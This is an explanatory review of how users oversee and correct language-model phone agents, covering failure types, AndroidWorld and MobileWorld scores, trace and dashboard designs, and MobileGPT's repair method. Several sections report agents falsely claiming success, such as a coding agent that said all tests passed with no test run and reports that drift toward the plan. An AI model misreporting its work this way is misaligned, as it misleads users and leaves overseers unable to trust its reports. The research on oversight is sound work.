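# User correction of language-model phone agents: when it improves reliability and when it adds burden

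## How phone agents work and why they go wrong

A phone agent is a program that uses a language model to operate a phone's apps and carry out a user's typed or spoken request. It taps, types and scrolls through the same screens a person would use, so it can work in apps that have no API. Earlier phone automation followed fixed scripts, which broke when an app changed its layout. Since about 2023, developers have instead used language models to read the screen and choose the next action.

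User correction is anything a person does to find a phone agent's mistake, fix it and, with some agents, prevent it from happening again. It is useful when a quick check or a short instruction saves a task that would otherwise fail, and a burden when supervising the agent takes longer than doing the task by hand. Much depends on how often agents fail and in what way. Almost all the evidence on this comes from tests without users, most of them run on emulators, which are programs that imitate an Android phone on a computer.

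### One request, step by step

A run is one attempt at a request, such as "send Bob a message", from the first action to the last. The agent starts by reading the screen as text or as a screenshot, and many agents use both. The text is a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels that Android exposes to accessibility services, such as screen readers for blind people. The screenshot shows what a person sees, including icons and colours.

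Next the model chooses a sub-task, a group of actions with one purpose. Here the first might be "open the conversation with Bob" and the second "write and send the message". The model then chooses one action within the sub-task, such as tapping the messaging app's search field. The agent's software executes the tap, and the agent reads the screen again, because the app may have opened a keyboard, covered the field with a pop-up or done nothing. The agent repeats this cycle to type "Bob", tap the matching contact, tap the text field, type the message and tap Send. The loop ends when the model marks the task as done, stops without finishing it or reaches the step limit.

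The second reading matters because when Android accepts a tap, the agent learns only that the tap went through, not that it worked. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own agent, which was built as an installable Android app. Some apps deliberately ask for confirmation before making a change. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meituan, a Chinese delivery app, where the first tap on "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation and leaves the setting as it was. An agent that stopped there would wrongly report that it had disabled quick pay.

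Phone agents carry out this loop in different ways. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes Minitap, an open-source agent in which five separate model-driven parts share the work of planning, tracking sub-tasks, reading the device, deciding and issuing commands. When the researchers merged the five into one, success on 90 test tasks fell by 26 percentage points. Other agents can act without using the screen. The system in *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) can also run device commands and call outside tools for jobs such as email, so a user watching the phone may not see part of the run.

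### The errors a user may meet

In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied where agents fail in everyday use. They wrote 75 tasks for 25 common Android apps and ran them on an emulator with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini. Each model did every task once with screen text alone and once with screen text plus a screenshot, and the researchers then reviewed the logs of all 300 runs. Both models are old now, so their success rates of 27% to 33% are weak evidence of how well current agents perform, but their failures are still useful examples of each kind of error.

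An agent can misread the request. In Google Maps, the models sometimes misunderstood an instruction about a location and searched for the wrong route. The request may also lack a detail. "Send Bob a message" doesn't say what to send, and the user may know two Bobs. A human assistant would ask, but an agent may guess. An agent that operates apps well may still be poor at asking. The phone maker vivo built a test in which nearly 40% of the tasks call for consulting the user. According to the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), PhoneBuddy, a small open model, scored 39% on vivo's test and 83% on AndroidWorld, a standard test of phone agents.

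An agent that understands the request can still pursue the wrong sub-task or skip one. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to make a call, hang up and then send a message, the models often failed to press the final Send button. Agents also make smaller errors within the right sub-task, such as pressing the wrong button. When creating a contact, models mixed up the fields for last name and phone number. Given only the screen's text, they could not find the red icon that ends a call, though it was obvious in the screenshot.

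An agent gets stuck in an endless loop when it repeats a failing action or keeps looking for something it has already passed. In one task, the agent had to summarize reviews of a phone's battery. The screen text included the title of Chrome's AI-written overview but not its content, so the agent kept browsing.

A false report of success is the worst of these for the user, because nothing prompts them to check the result. Ying and colleagues measured how often agents on AndroidWorld declared a task complete when the test's own check of the phone showed it was not. The share was 14.5% for FinalRun, 8.0% for Coati with its checking switched off, and 5.4% for Coati with checking on. In one earlier run, Coati had to hide every listing marked "Sold" in a car-market app. It hid one of six and reported that it had finished. The other five were below the visible part of the list, and a check of the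 final screen did not catch the error.

Favreau and colleagues sorted 105 failures of a simple one-model agent from 2026, using two language models as judges and a human author to settle disagreements. The most common failures were in perceiving the screen or locating the right element (31 cases), followed by repetitive loops (20). In 10 cases the agent lost track of steps it had already completed, and in 9 it failed to enter text properly. Only 7 failures came from misunderstanding the task and 5 from stopping too early. The two judges agreed only moderately and many cases didn't fit neatly into one category, so the order is more reliable than the exact counts. That order suggests that most corrections will concern a particular screen rather than the meaning of the request.

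User instructions cannot fix every failure. In about a third of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the app did not expose any screen elements to the agent. This happened in Instagram, Reddit and Spotify, among other apps. A screenshot sometimes let the model work out the right next step, but it still had no element to press. Across all tasks, adding screenshots gave GPT-4o four more successes and o4-mini three more, at roughly 25 times the model cost. Each task was run only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

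### Screens full of the user's own content

Test phones usually hold tidy, invented data, but real phones hold hundreds of chats, orders and saved posts, which make the agent's job harder. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, filled simulated versions of ten apps with content for ten invented users and gave six fairly small open models the same kinds of task. The models' success rate on the sub-goals (intermediate objectives within a task) they reached was 12 percentage points lower on screens whose content depended on the user than on screens that look alike for everyone. The drop appeared in all six models and was larger when the target itself came from the user's content.

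The typical mistake was choosing an item similar to the target. An agent would open a post with nearly the right title instead of scrolling until the correct one appeared. This happened even when the request named the target exactly, so wording the request more carefully only partly helps. For the message to Bob, the risk is in the chat list, where a group named "Bob's birthday" may appear above Bob.

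The effect on whole tasks is less certain. The success rate was 46.6% for personal targets and 53.5% for shared ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. Park and colleagues also replayed recordings from 83 real phone users and found success about 5 points lower on screens with user-specific labels, but the tasks on those screens were also different.

### How small errors add up

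Suppose a run needs n steps, every one of them must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The chance that the whole run succeeds is then

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right with probability p = 0.90 completes a ten-step run with probability P = 0.35, so it fails about two runs in three. With p = 0.99, P rises to 0.90 and the agent fails about one run in ten. Longer requests require higher accuracy per step to succeed as often. To finish 98% of thirteen-step runs without an error, an agent would have to get about 99.8% of steps right.

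Agents can recover from errors, which raises their success rate above pⁿ. In three passes through AndroidWorld, Coati's checker rejected 61 claims of completion, and the agent went on to solve 40 of those tasks. A well-timed correction by the user also raises the success rate above pⁿ.

Errors also cluster. Suppose an agent completes every step correctly in half of a user's apps and 80% of steps in the rest, for an average of 90%. Its ten-step runs would succeed 55% of the time, compared with 35% if every step in every app had a 90% chance of success, and all the failures would be in the second group of apps. Repeated runs of the same tasks show a similar pattern. Coati succeeded on 86.5% of AndroidWorld tasks on average. If its failures fell at random, it would have solved about 65% of the tasks in all three attempts, but it solved 82%. The same tasks kept failing, so a user could learn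 which requests need watching.

The formula leaves out the work that an unnoticed error creates for the user. Favreau and colleagues point out that if the first action fails silently, the following ones run on the wrong screen. The formula counts that run as failed, but the user also has to find and perhaps undo several wrong actions, such as a message typed into the wrong person's chat.

### How good the best agents are

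The AndroidWorld benchmark has 116 tasks in 20 apps and scores agents by the phone's final state, not by what the agent claims. People complete 80% of the tasks. On 9 November 2026, the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, each based on a single run. Favreau and colleagues ran Minitap on the tasks three times, with new names, dates and other details, using emulators and real Pixel phones. Its average success rate was 98.0%. It solved every task at least once, and 94.0% of them in all three runs.

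These scores depend heavily on how many steps the agent is allowed. Ying and colleagues re-ran three leading agents on one emulator with the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and held them to AndroidWorld's official step limits, which are about ten for a simple task. The agents' usual settings allow up to about 120.

| Agent | Leaderboard score | Re-run under official step limits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis | 99.1% | 77.6% |
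| FinalRun | 97.4% | 59.9% |
| Midscene.js | 93.1% | 59.1% |

Coati reached its 86.5% under the same limits. Most of the other agents' failures were runs cut off before the end, not wrong decisions. *AndroidFlux* (2026) reports 71.6% for a separate re-run of FinalRun. With enough steps, the best agents complete nearly every task on this test, but a user who watches has to wait through the detours. Even Coati took almost three minutes per task on average.

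MobileWorld is a harder test. According to *From Interaction to Capability* (2026), its screen-only part has 117 tasks in 15 apps, and in 62 of them the agent must carry information across two or three apps. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) states that Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent set the record in July 2026, scoring 82.1% with a limit of 50 steps and 85.5% with a limit of 100. The next best model in the report's comparison scored 73.2%. The screen-only part excludes tasks in which the agent may question a simulated user, so these scores are for agents working alone.

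On real phones, the same agent completed 92.2% of 409 everyday tasks in Chinese apps, in a test that Alibaba designed itself. The figure excludes runs spoiled by expired logins, CAPTCHAs or network faults, which users would have to deal with at home. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) stresses that a final success rate also doesn't show how steadily an agent worked. A run that went through three wrong screens before reaching Bob scores the same as one that went straight to him.

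### What the user can do, and how studies measure it

A user can inspect, correct, take over from or extend a phone agent. Inspecting means following what the agent does without changing it, either live or afterwards in a trace, the record of the run. Li and colleagues log decisions and tool calls separately from screenshots and taps, because a badly chosen tool shows up in the first log and a badly aimed tap in the second. Correcting means telling the agent what should be different ("the other Bob") and letting it carry on. In a takeover, the user operates the app directly, for example to enter a password, and then returns control to the agent. Extending means giving the agent something it lacked, such as a new sub-task, for use in later runs. MobileGPT, which stores and reuses sub-tasks, works partly in this way. Commercial phone agents differ in which of these controls they offer.

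Studies with people have to measure effort as well as success. The most common questionnaire is the System Usability Scale (SUS), in which participants rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with each of ten statements. Researchers reverse the negatively worded ones, convert each answer to 0–4 points, add up the points and multiply by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. The average across many products is around 68, and the score is not a percentage. For workload, many studies use the NASA Task Load Index, which has six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

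Both questionnaires measure users' impressions, and a person may rate an agent highly without noticing that it got the task wrong. Completion time is more objective, provided the study specifies whether it includes time the user spent on other things while the agent worked. Measuring trust requires both ratings and observations of behaviour, especially overreliance, which means accepting a wrong result as right.

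To compare two designs, researchers often report an effect size such as Hedges' g. It is the difference between the two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

Suppose twelve people finish a task in an average of 120 seconds with one agent, twelve others average 100 seconds with another, and the pooled standard deviation is 40 seconds. Dividing the 20-second difference by the standard deviation gives 0.50, which the correction for small samples reduces to a g of 0.48. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But with groups this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 1.3, so the second agent may not save any time.

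## How users find the step that went wrong

Before users can correct an agent, they have to notice that something went wrong and work out where. For example, a user can easily say "No, the other Bob," but only after seeing which chat the agent opened.

People look for errors both during a run and after it. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), 17 experienced developers described monitoring their coding agents in real time and reviewing the work afterwards. Someone watching live needs to see the current screen and the next action, while someone returning to a finished run needs to know which of its many actions matter. Most experiments have tested review after the run, and most have used web or coding agents. The most detailed evidence comes from three studies of a web agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin,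 Mozannar and colleagues, 2026).

### Ways of showing a run

If the agent opens the group "Bob's birthday" instead of the chat with Bob and sends the message there, a live view shows the mistake as it happens, but only to someone who is watching. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to price aquarium tickets and assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because of a question the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

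A step list lets users review a run afterwards, but its wording can hide mistakes. Suppose the agent taps "Bob's birthday" when it meant to open the conversation with Bob. The user can spot the mistake if the list says "Tapped 'Bob's birthday'", but not if it says "Opened the conversation with Bob". Step lists are also long. For *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers reviewed 96 recorded runs of web agents and marked the steps a person would need to check the answer. The runs averaged 12 steps, of which only three were needed. The rest were page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

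Screenshots show the app itself, including the group's name at the top of the chat, so they can expose a false entry in the step list. One participant in the Microsoft research read in the log that the agent had added three items to a pizza order and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. However, a screenshot leaves out anything below the visible part of the page, which is where the car listings that Coati missed were.

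A summary is the quickest view to read, and the agent usually writes it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the software's log of their actions in 5,115 real sessions. The average report mentioned about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so most of the omissions were unavoidable, and many were harmless.

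The same researchers also found a less innocent pattern. They turned each agent's plan (P), action log (L) and final report (R) into sequences of action types, such as reading or editing a file, and calculated

drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Here LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two records share in the same order, and |R| is the length of the report's sequence. A positive value means the report fits the plan better than it fits the actual run. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan (rank correlation 0.55). This result concerns the order of actions and doesn't prove that the reports were false, but some were. One agent reported that all tests had passed when the log contained no test run. A phone agent would make the same mistake if it reported "Message sent" without having tapped Send.

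A progress map arranges the visited screens by app and sub-task so that users can see where the agent went wrong. Bian, Song and colleagues (2026) built one for a phone agent in *DroidRetriever*. With links from a result to its evidence, the user instead starts with a claim, such as a price, and opens the screen it came from. An ordinary web link often loses the filters and sorting that the agent applied, so HANSEL reopens the page in the state the agent saw. These links can't take users to a page that the agent should have visited but didn't.

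### Three studies of a web agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worked with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft web agent whose users can edit its plan, watch its browser and take over. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

The first study tested the agent's existing trace, which combined a plan, a list of actions, summaries, screenshots and a live view. Participants ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, a list of tuna appetizers in 5 of 10, and the savings from annual aquarium passes in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer, so the error counts include failed repairs as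 well as missed errors.

Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. People who check this way notice an absurd price but miss a wrong one that looks plausible.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays:

- Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes.
- Citation explained the answer in a short text, with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
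- Specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

For the message to Bob, a requirement would be that the recipient is Bob, and an assumption would be that "Bob" means the Bob the user wrote to most recently.

Eight of the 12 participants had been in the first study. Participants imagined coming back to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The full trace was always available beside the new display. Each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer.

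| Design | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

Specification came out ahead, but the percentages for wrong answers amount to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. The designs were tested on different tasks, so some errors may have been easier to find. Scoring also differed, because "insufficient information" counted as a correct judgement for both of Citation's wrong answers but for only one of the two in each of the other designs. Specification was also the slowest design. Its users went back to the full trace more often than the others did, and one complained that the design broke up the context.

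The third study was a controlled comparison of two displays. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They saw four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the same trace plus highlights, a list of requirements and assumptions, and links from each item to the evidence. The researchers balanced which tasks appeared with which display. In the list, a green tick marked requirements the agent had met, a yellow question mark those that remained unknown, and a red cross those the evidence contradicted.

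Participants who recognized a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace (g = −0.65). Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73% (g = 0.18). When participants accepted a wrong answer, however, their confidence was higher with the new interface (g = 0.85). The reported percentages and averages imply these counts:

| Answer and judgement | Ordinary trace: number, average confidence (1–7) | New interface: number, average confidence (1–7) |
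|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rejected | 13, 3.5 | 13, 4.2 |
| Wrong, accepted | 11, 3.6 | 11, 4.8 |
| Right, accepted | 22, 5.0 | 24, 4.7 |
| Right, rejected | 2, 1.5 | 0 |

Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary trace and the new interface. The new interface's small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary trace. Its effect on confidence matters more. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, and that doubt could have led them to check again. This difference disappeared with the new interface.

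The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported meeting it. They suspect that these ticks raised confidence, but they did not test this separately.

### What such small studies can show

Twelve participants are enough to discover common problems but too few to measure how much a new design helps. If a display confuses a quarter of its users, the chance that at least one of the 12 runs into the problem is 1 − 0.75¹² ≈ 97%.

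The 95% confidence interval for faster error finding runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be large or absent. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. The interval for confidence in missed errors, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The speed and confidence results come from subsets of 13 and 11 judgements per display, several of them by the same person. The participants had experience with agents, and first-time users may check differently.

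A second experiment, Zhang and colleagues' test of HANSEL, supports the pattern. In it, 14 people, most of them connected with a university, checked eight answers from a web agent and corrected them if necessary. For half of the tasks they had HANSEL's live evidence pages, and for the other half they had the answer with ordinary source links. The step list was available in both conditions. Tasks that ended with a correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it, a statistically significant difference.

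Accuracy again improved too little to be conclusive. When the agent was wrong, participants reached the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Their average confidence across all tasks rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some participants used the evidence pages as a starting point for their own check. Others only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions, without asking whether those actions were correct.

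Both experiments therefore suggest that better access to evidence saves users time and makes them more confident, but neither shows that it helps them catch more errors. Participants in both could also search the web themselves, which few people would take the trouble to do at home when ordering a pizza, and this probably narrowed the gap between displays.

### Why a reasonable-looking process misleads

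Participants in the second Microsoft study who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants found errors at the lowest rate with Flowchart, the design that most emphasized the process.

A sensible process is weak evidence because failed runs usually have one too: few of the failures that Favreau and colleagues sorted came from misunderstanding the task. Bayes' rule shows how little a good plan should reassure the user:

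odds after checking = odds before × P(observation | right) / P(observation | wrong)

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of successful runs and 85% of failed ones. Seeing a reasonable process raises the probability that the run succeeded to about 82%. Suppose the user instead checks the recipient's name, which is correct in every successful run but in only 20% of failed ones. A correct name raises the probability to about 95%. The name is much stronger evidence than the process and takes less time to check.

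Other signs of success have the same weakness. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not catch. The instructions explained that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants found and fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed defects that made the checks fail.

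Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that difference is the time the fix itself took, so it doesn't show that extra checking alone would have doubled the success rate. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. On a phone, knowing how a banking app normally behaves may therefore help more than knowing how agents work.

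### DroidRetriever's dashboard

DroidRetriever searches several apps on an Android phone and combines what it finds in a report. A user might ask for the earliest pickup time at the nearest branch of a cookie shop. The system chooses suitable apps, such as Uber Eats and DoorDash, and creates a sub-task for each.

Before every action, a purple rectangle flashes around the target and a short note describes the step, for example "Tap [Texas]". A user who is watching can stop the agent before it taps. Users who aren't watching can use a dashboard. The top of the dashboard lists the sub-tasks and ticks off the finished ones. Below the list, an exploration map shows screenshots in the order the agent visited the screens, with a tab for each app and search term. A finger icon marks each tap, a blue highlight marks the current screen, green marks the pages saved for the report, and an orange border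 marks where the user stepped in.

If the agent's report lacks a price from one app, the user can open that app's tab and follow the screenshots to the step where the agent went wrong. With a chat log, the user would have to reconstruct the steps from messages.

The system also pauses when a language model detects a login, payment, deletion or other sensitive screen. The phone vibrates and prompts the user to take over. The pauses are triggered by risky screens rather than by mistakes, so an agent can open the wrong restaurant's menu without triggering one.

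Key points in the finished report link to screenshots with the source text highlighted. The software finds that text by comparing the report's wording with the words on the saved screens. These links help the user catch an invented number, but they cannot establish that the agent chose the right product or looked at every relevant page.

### What DroidRetriever's user studies measured

Bian and colleagues ran three studies with 51 participants. The first tested only the system's report writer. Sixteen people extracted information from fixed screenshots for 13 tasks, on a desktop platform that imitated scrolling on a phone. They could take notes in any form and were not asked for a finished report. The system's reports covered more of the required points than the participants' notes and were about as accurate. Participants rated the reports better than their own notes in 110 of 208 cases,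 equal in 77 and worse in 21. This comparison shows the value of automatic summarizing, but participants had no agent run to supervise.

The second study used a real phone with a 5.8-inch screen. Its 22 participants worked on 14 single-app tasks and eight that involved several apps. The researchers compared six methods: searching by hand, DroidRetriever, web search with Qwen, web search with ChatGPT, Claude Computer Use and the phone agent Mobile-Agent-v2. Participants could intervene at any time.

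DroidRetriever took about as long as searching by hand but felt much easier. On a scale from 1 to 5, average mental effort fell from 3.6 to 1.7 for single-app tasks and from 4.4 to 1.2 for tasks across apps. Confidence in the outcome rose from 4.0 to 4.5 for tasks across apps and did not change significantly for single-app tasks. Its reports covered about as much as people found by hand and were similarly accurate.

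Most of the drop in effort probably comes from automation, since the agent did the tapping, remembering and summarizing. Comparisons with the other automated systems don't isolate the dashboard's effect either, because those systems differed from DroidRetriever in many ways. The web searches could not log in to the user's apps, while Claude Computer Use and Mobile-Agent-v2, both now old, used other models and other kinds of memory. No group used DroidRetriever with its dashboard switched off, so the study cannot separate the effect of transparency from that of automation.

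The study offers some indirect evidence that people noticed errors. Without help, the agent reached the right screens in 77% of tasks. Participants intervened in 33% of tasks, and 62.5% of the interventions corrected an error. But the researchers did not count the errors that participants overlooked, so the share of errors they found is unknown. Visible detours also prompted unnecessary help. In 12.5% of interventions, the agent could have recovered by itself. Another 10.4% stopped redundant work, which took participants time to recognize.

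Only the third study included direct questions about transparency. Thirteen new participants, four of them professionals with experience of mobile agents, tried five methods on tasks they chose themselves and then gave interviews. Eleven found the dashboard clear. Twelve named the progress display and the option to take over at any time as the most valuable features. One said that finding Claude's mistakes required constant monitoring, and another complained that its chat window "keeps bubbling up messages". Participants could often spot an error immediately in apps they knew, but they needed the record of the run to locate it in unfamiliar ones.

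These comments are good evidence that people liked the dashboard and felt in control. It is unclear whether they also found more errors, especially since the Microsoft participants felt more confident without catching more. To test this directly, researchers could show people the same recorded runs, some with known errors, with either the map or a plain step list. They could then count the errors people found and the correct steps they rejected, and measure how long they took.

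### What a small screen changes

The interface in the third Microsoft study displayed the task, answer, checklist, step list and screenshots side by side. Some participants asked for fewer panels, even on a computer. A phone has room for roughly one of these at a time, so a user checking a price in the answer has to remember it while looking for it in a screenshot. If the agent is operating the visible screen, opening the trace may also cover the app the user wants to watch.

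Shrinking the evidence can make it unreadable. Six of the 14 HANSEL participants opened pages in a separate browser because the embedded versions were too small to read, although two of them blamed the study's remote-control software. DroidRetriever keeps screenshots at full width. It scrolls down four times, by about two-thirds of a screen each time, and joins the screenshots into one image nearly four screens tall. Anything further down the page is not recorded. The highlight means the user doesn't have to search the whole image.

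A phone can partly compensate with sound and vibration. DroidRetriever's users wanted such signals for risky steps so they didn't have to keep watching the screen. Blind users need more than an alert, because a map made of screenshots helps them little. In the field study for *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), blind and low-vision people used an agent that operates on-screen interfaces, and they rarely noticed when it made a choice for them. They mostly noticed when the gap was obvious, such as when they hadn't given a time for a meeting and the agent picked the default. Participants could review past actions but wanted clearer feedback while the agent was working.

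None of these studies showed the same trace on both a phone and a larger screen, so we don't know how many errors people miss because of screen size.

### Too much detail or too little

An error is hard to find among the routine steps in a full trace, and a short summary may leave it out. Participants in the Microsoft studies asked for an overview that let them open the details. Deciding what to include in that overview is the harder problem.

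For a message, the useful facts are the recipient's name as the app displays it, the text, and whether the message appears in the chat. The user can quickly compare all three with the request without reading how the agent found the contact. For a hotel search, the overview would need the dates, room type and total price, each linked to its screen. It should also list what the agent could not find. One participant ranked Specification first for doing this, since the other two designs had conveyed confidence when there was little basis for it.

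Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any outcome the agent claims if the log contains no action that verified it. "Message sent" would then carry a warning unless the agent had looked at the chat again after tapping Send. A checklist that the agent fills in without verifying each item doesn't give users this protection, because the agent can tick an item that is false.

Assumptions are harder to condense because an agent makes small choices throughout a run. Participants praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. But listing every assumption would recreate the long trace, so one participant suggested putting the most important first. Even the requirements were too much for some people. Another participant, given a long list of requirements, expected to check only a few in everyday use.

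## Correcting sub-tasks and actions, and reusing the correction

A user who has found the faulty step can fix it for the current run and, with some agents, save the fix for later runs. Saving the fix helps most when an agent keeps failing at the same request, as Coati did on some test tasks. *MobileGPT* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a phone agent that lets users do both.

MobileGPT used OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo to read screens and choose actions, and the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo for smaller jobs such as filling in names. Both models are old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes, but the repair method doesn't depend on them. Part of the method comes from a much older technique, in which users teach a phone by showing it what to do.

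### Teaching by demonstration

In programming by demonstration, a user performs a task once and the software turns the recorded actions into a script. The simplest tools, macro recorders, store where the user tapped on the screen and repeat those taps. A macro recorded while messaging Bob will message Bob every time, even when the user wants to message someone else.

*SUGILITE* (2017) introduced a more flexible version for Android. When the system did not know how to carry out a spoken command, the user demonstrated the task in the ordinary apps. *Demonstration + Natural Language* (Li, Mitchell and Myers, 2021), a later review of the project, explains how one demonstration can cover many requests. Suppose a user says "order a cup of iced cappuccino" and then orders it in the Starbucks app. SUGILITE compares the words of the command with the labels of the items the user tapped. "Iced cappuccino"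 appears in both, so the system treats it as a parameter, a value that can change between runs. It then collects the other drinks in the same menu as possible values, so the user can later ask for a latte without another demonstration.

A demonstration records what the user did but not why. A user who taps a restaurant could be choosing it because it has the most reviews, is the cheapest steakhouse or offers 1,000 bonus points. SUGILITE therefore asks the user to explain an ambiguous tap aloud. It highlights the intended item in red and any other items that fit the explanation are highlighted in yellow. The user then refines the explanation to rule out the yellow items.

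The same research group added Sovite, a way to repair misunderstood commands. It shows a screenshot of the app it would use, with the values from the command highlighted where they would go. If it has swapped the starting point and destination of an Uber ride, the user drags one onto the other. This lets the user catch a wrong value before the agent acts on it.

SUGILITE can't find buttons in apps that don't expose their screen elements. *VASTA* (2019) avoided this problem by using computer vision to recognize buttons and read text on the screen. Users of both systems still had to demonstrate each new kind of task before the phone could do it. An agent based on a language model can try the task first, so the user only has to demonstrate the part that fails.

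### MobileGPT's three stages and their repairs

MobileGPT works in three stages, called Explore, Select and Derive. In Explore, the model lists the sub-tasks that a screen offers. For Telegram's first screen, the list includes "Search", with the description "Search for a contact" and a parameter for the name. MobileGPT prepares most of these lists before the user requests anything, using a program that navigates the app at random. Covering 50 pages of an app took 10 to 15 minutes.

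In Select, the model receives the request, the current screen and the list of sub-tasks. It picks one and fills in its parameters, for example "Search" with the name "Bob". If it can't find a value, such as the text of the message, it prompts the user to supply it.

In Derive, the model carries out the sub-task one action at a time, identifying each target by its number in the list of screen elements. When the app moves to a new page or the model marks the sub-task as finished, MobileGPT returns to Select.

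MobileGPT detects some errors without help. Simple rules recognize a tap on an element that doesn't exist, a scroll that changes nothing and a repeated loop, and the model gets a message describing the problem. These rules can't recognize a perfectly valid tap on the wrong button. For such errors, the user has a different repair at each stage:

| Stage | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | The list of sub-tasks is missing one or contains a wrong one | Add or remove a sub-task |
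| Select | The model chose the wrong sub-task or filled in a wrong value | Change the choice or the value |
| Derive | The sub-task was right but the actions were wrong | Demonstrate the right actions |

The same visible mistake can need any of the three repairs. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find five-star hotels and types "5-star hotel" into the search field instead of tapping the five-star filter. The filter may be missing from the list of sub-tasks, which calls for an Explore repair. If the filter is on the list but the model chose "Search", the user has to change the choice. If the model chose the filter but then pressed the wrong element, the user has to demonstrate the tap. So the user needs to know why the step went wrong as well as where, and may not be able to tell from the screen alone.

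The model correctly answered 96.4% of Explore queries, 96.2% of Select queries and 99.1% of Derive queries. On this evidence, a user would more often have to correct which sub-tasks the agent knew about or chose than show it where to tap.

### One repair from pause to handback

Suppose a user asks for a message to Bob in Telegram. The agent correctly chooses "Search for a contact" but then scrolls through hundreds of names instead of using the search button. Lee and colleagues saw this error in their tests, although there the automatic messages were enough to correct it. Here the user steps in:

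1. The user taps MobileGPT's floating button. The run pauses and the user has control of the phone.
2. MobileGPT shows a visual summary of the run, with the sub-tasks and the actions within them. The user can find the fault there even without having watched the run, and can go back to an earlier screen if necessary. A sent message or deleted contact stays that way, so the user would have to put that right by hand.
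3. The user chooses to repair "Search for a contact" and demonstrates it by tapping the search button and typing "Bob".
4. The user hands control back. MobileGPT adds a note to the model's next prompt: "User repaired how to: Search for a contact".
5. The model reads the note and the new screen, and selects the next sub-task, which is to open the chat with Bob.

Without the note, the model might repeat its mistake or redo what the user has just done. The note is useful because it names the sub-task. If the model had only a record of a tap on element 5 and some typed text, it would have to guess the purpose of those actions.

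### How MobileGPT stores and reuses a repair

MobileGPT keeps a map of each app, made up of pages connected by sub-tasks. Screens that offer the same sub-tasks count as the same page, even if they look different. Each sub-task is stored with its actions. A learned task is a list of pages with the sub-task to perform on each.

Before saving an action, MobileGPT removes the details that apply only to the current run. Suppose the user has searched for Bob and now taps his name:

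| Stage of generalization | Stored action |
|---|---|
| The original tap | `click(ui_index=5)` |
| The element described by its properties | `click(id="contact", text="Bob")` |
| The name replaced by a parameter | `click(id="contact", text="[contact_name]")` |

When the user later asks for a message to Alice, MobileGPT reverses the process. It replaces the parameter with "Alice", looks for a contact with that text and finds it at, say, position 6, so the action still works if new contacts have changed the order of the list.

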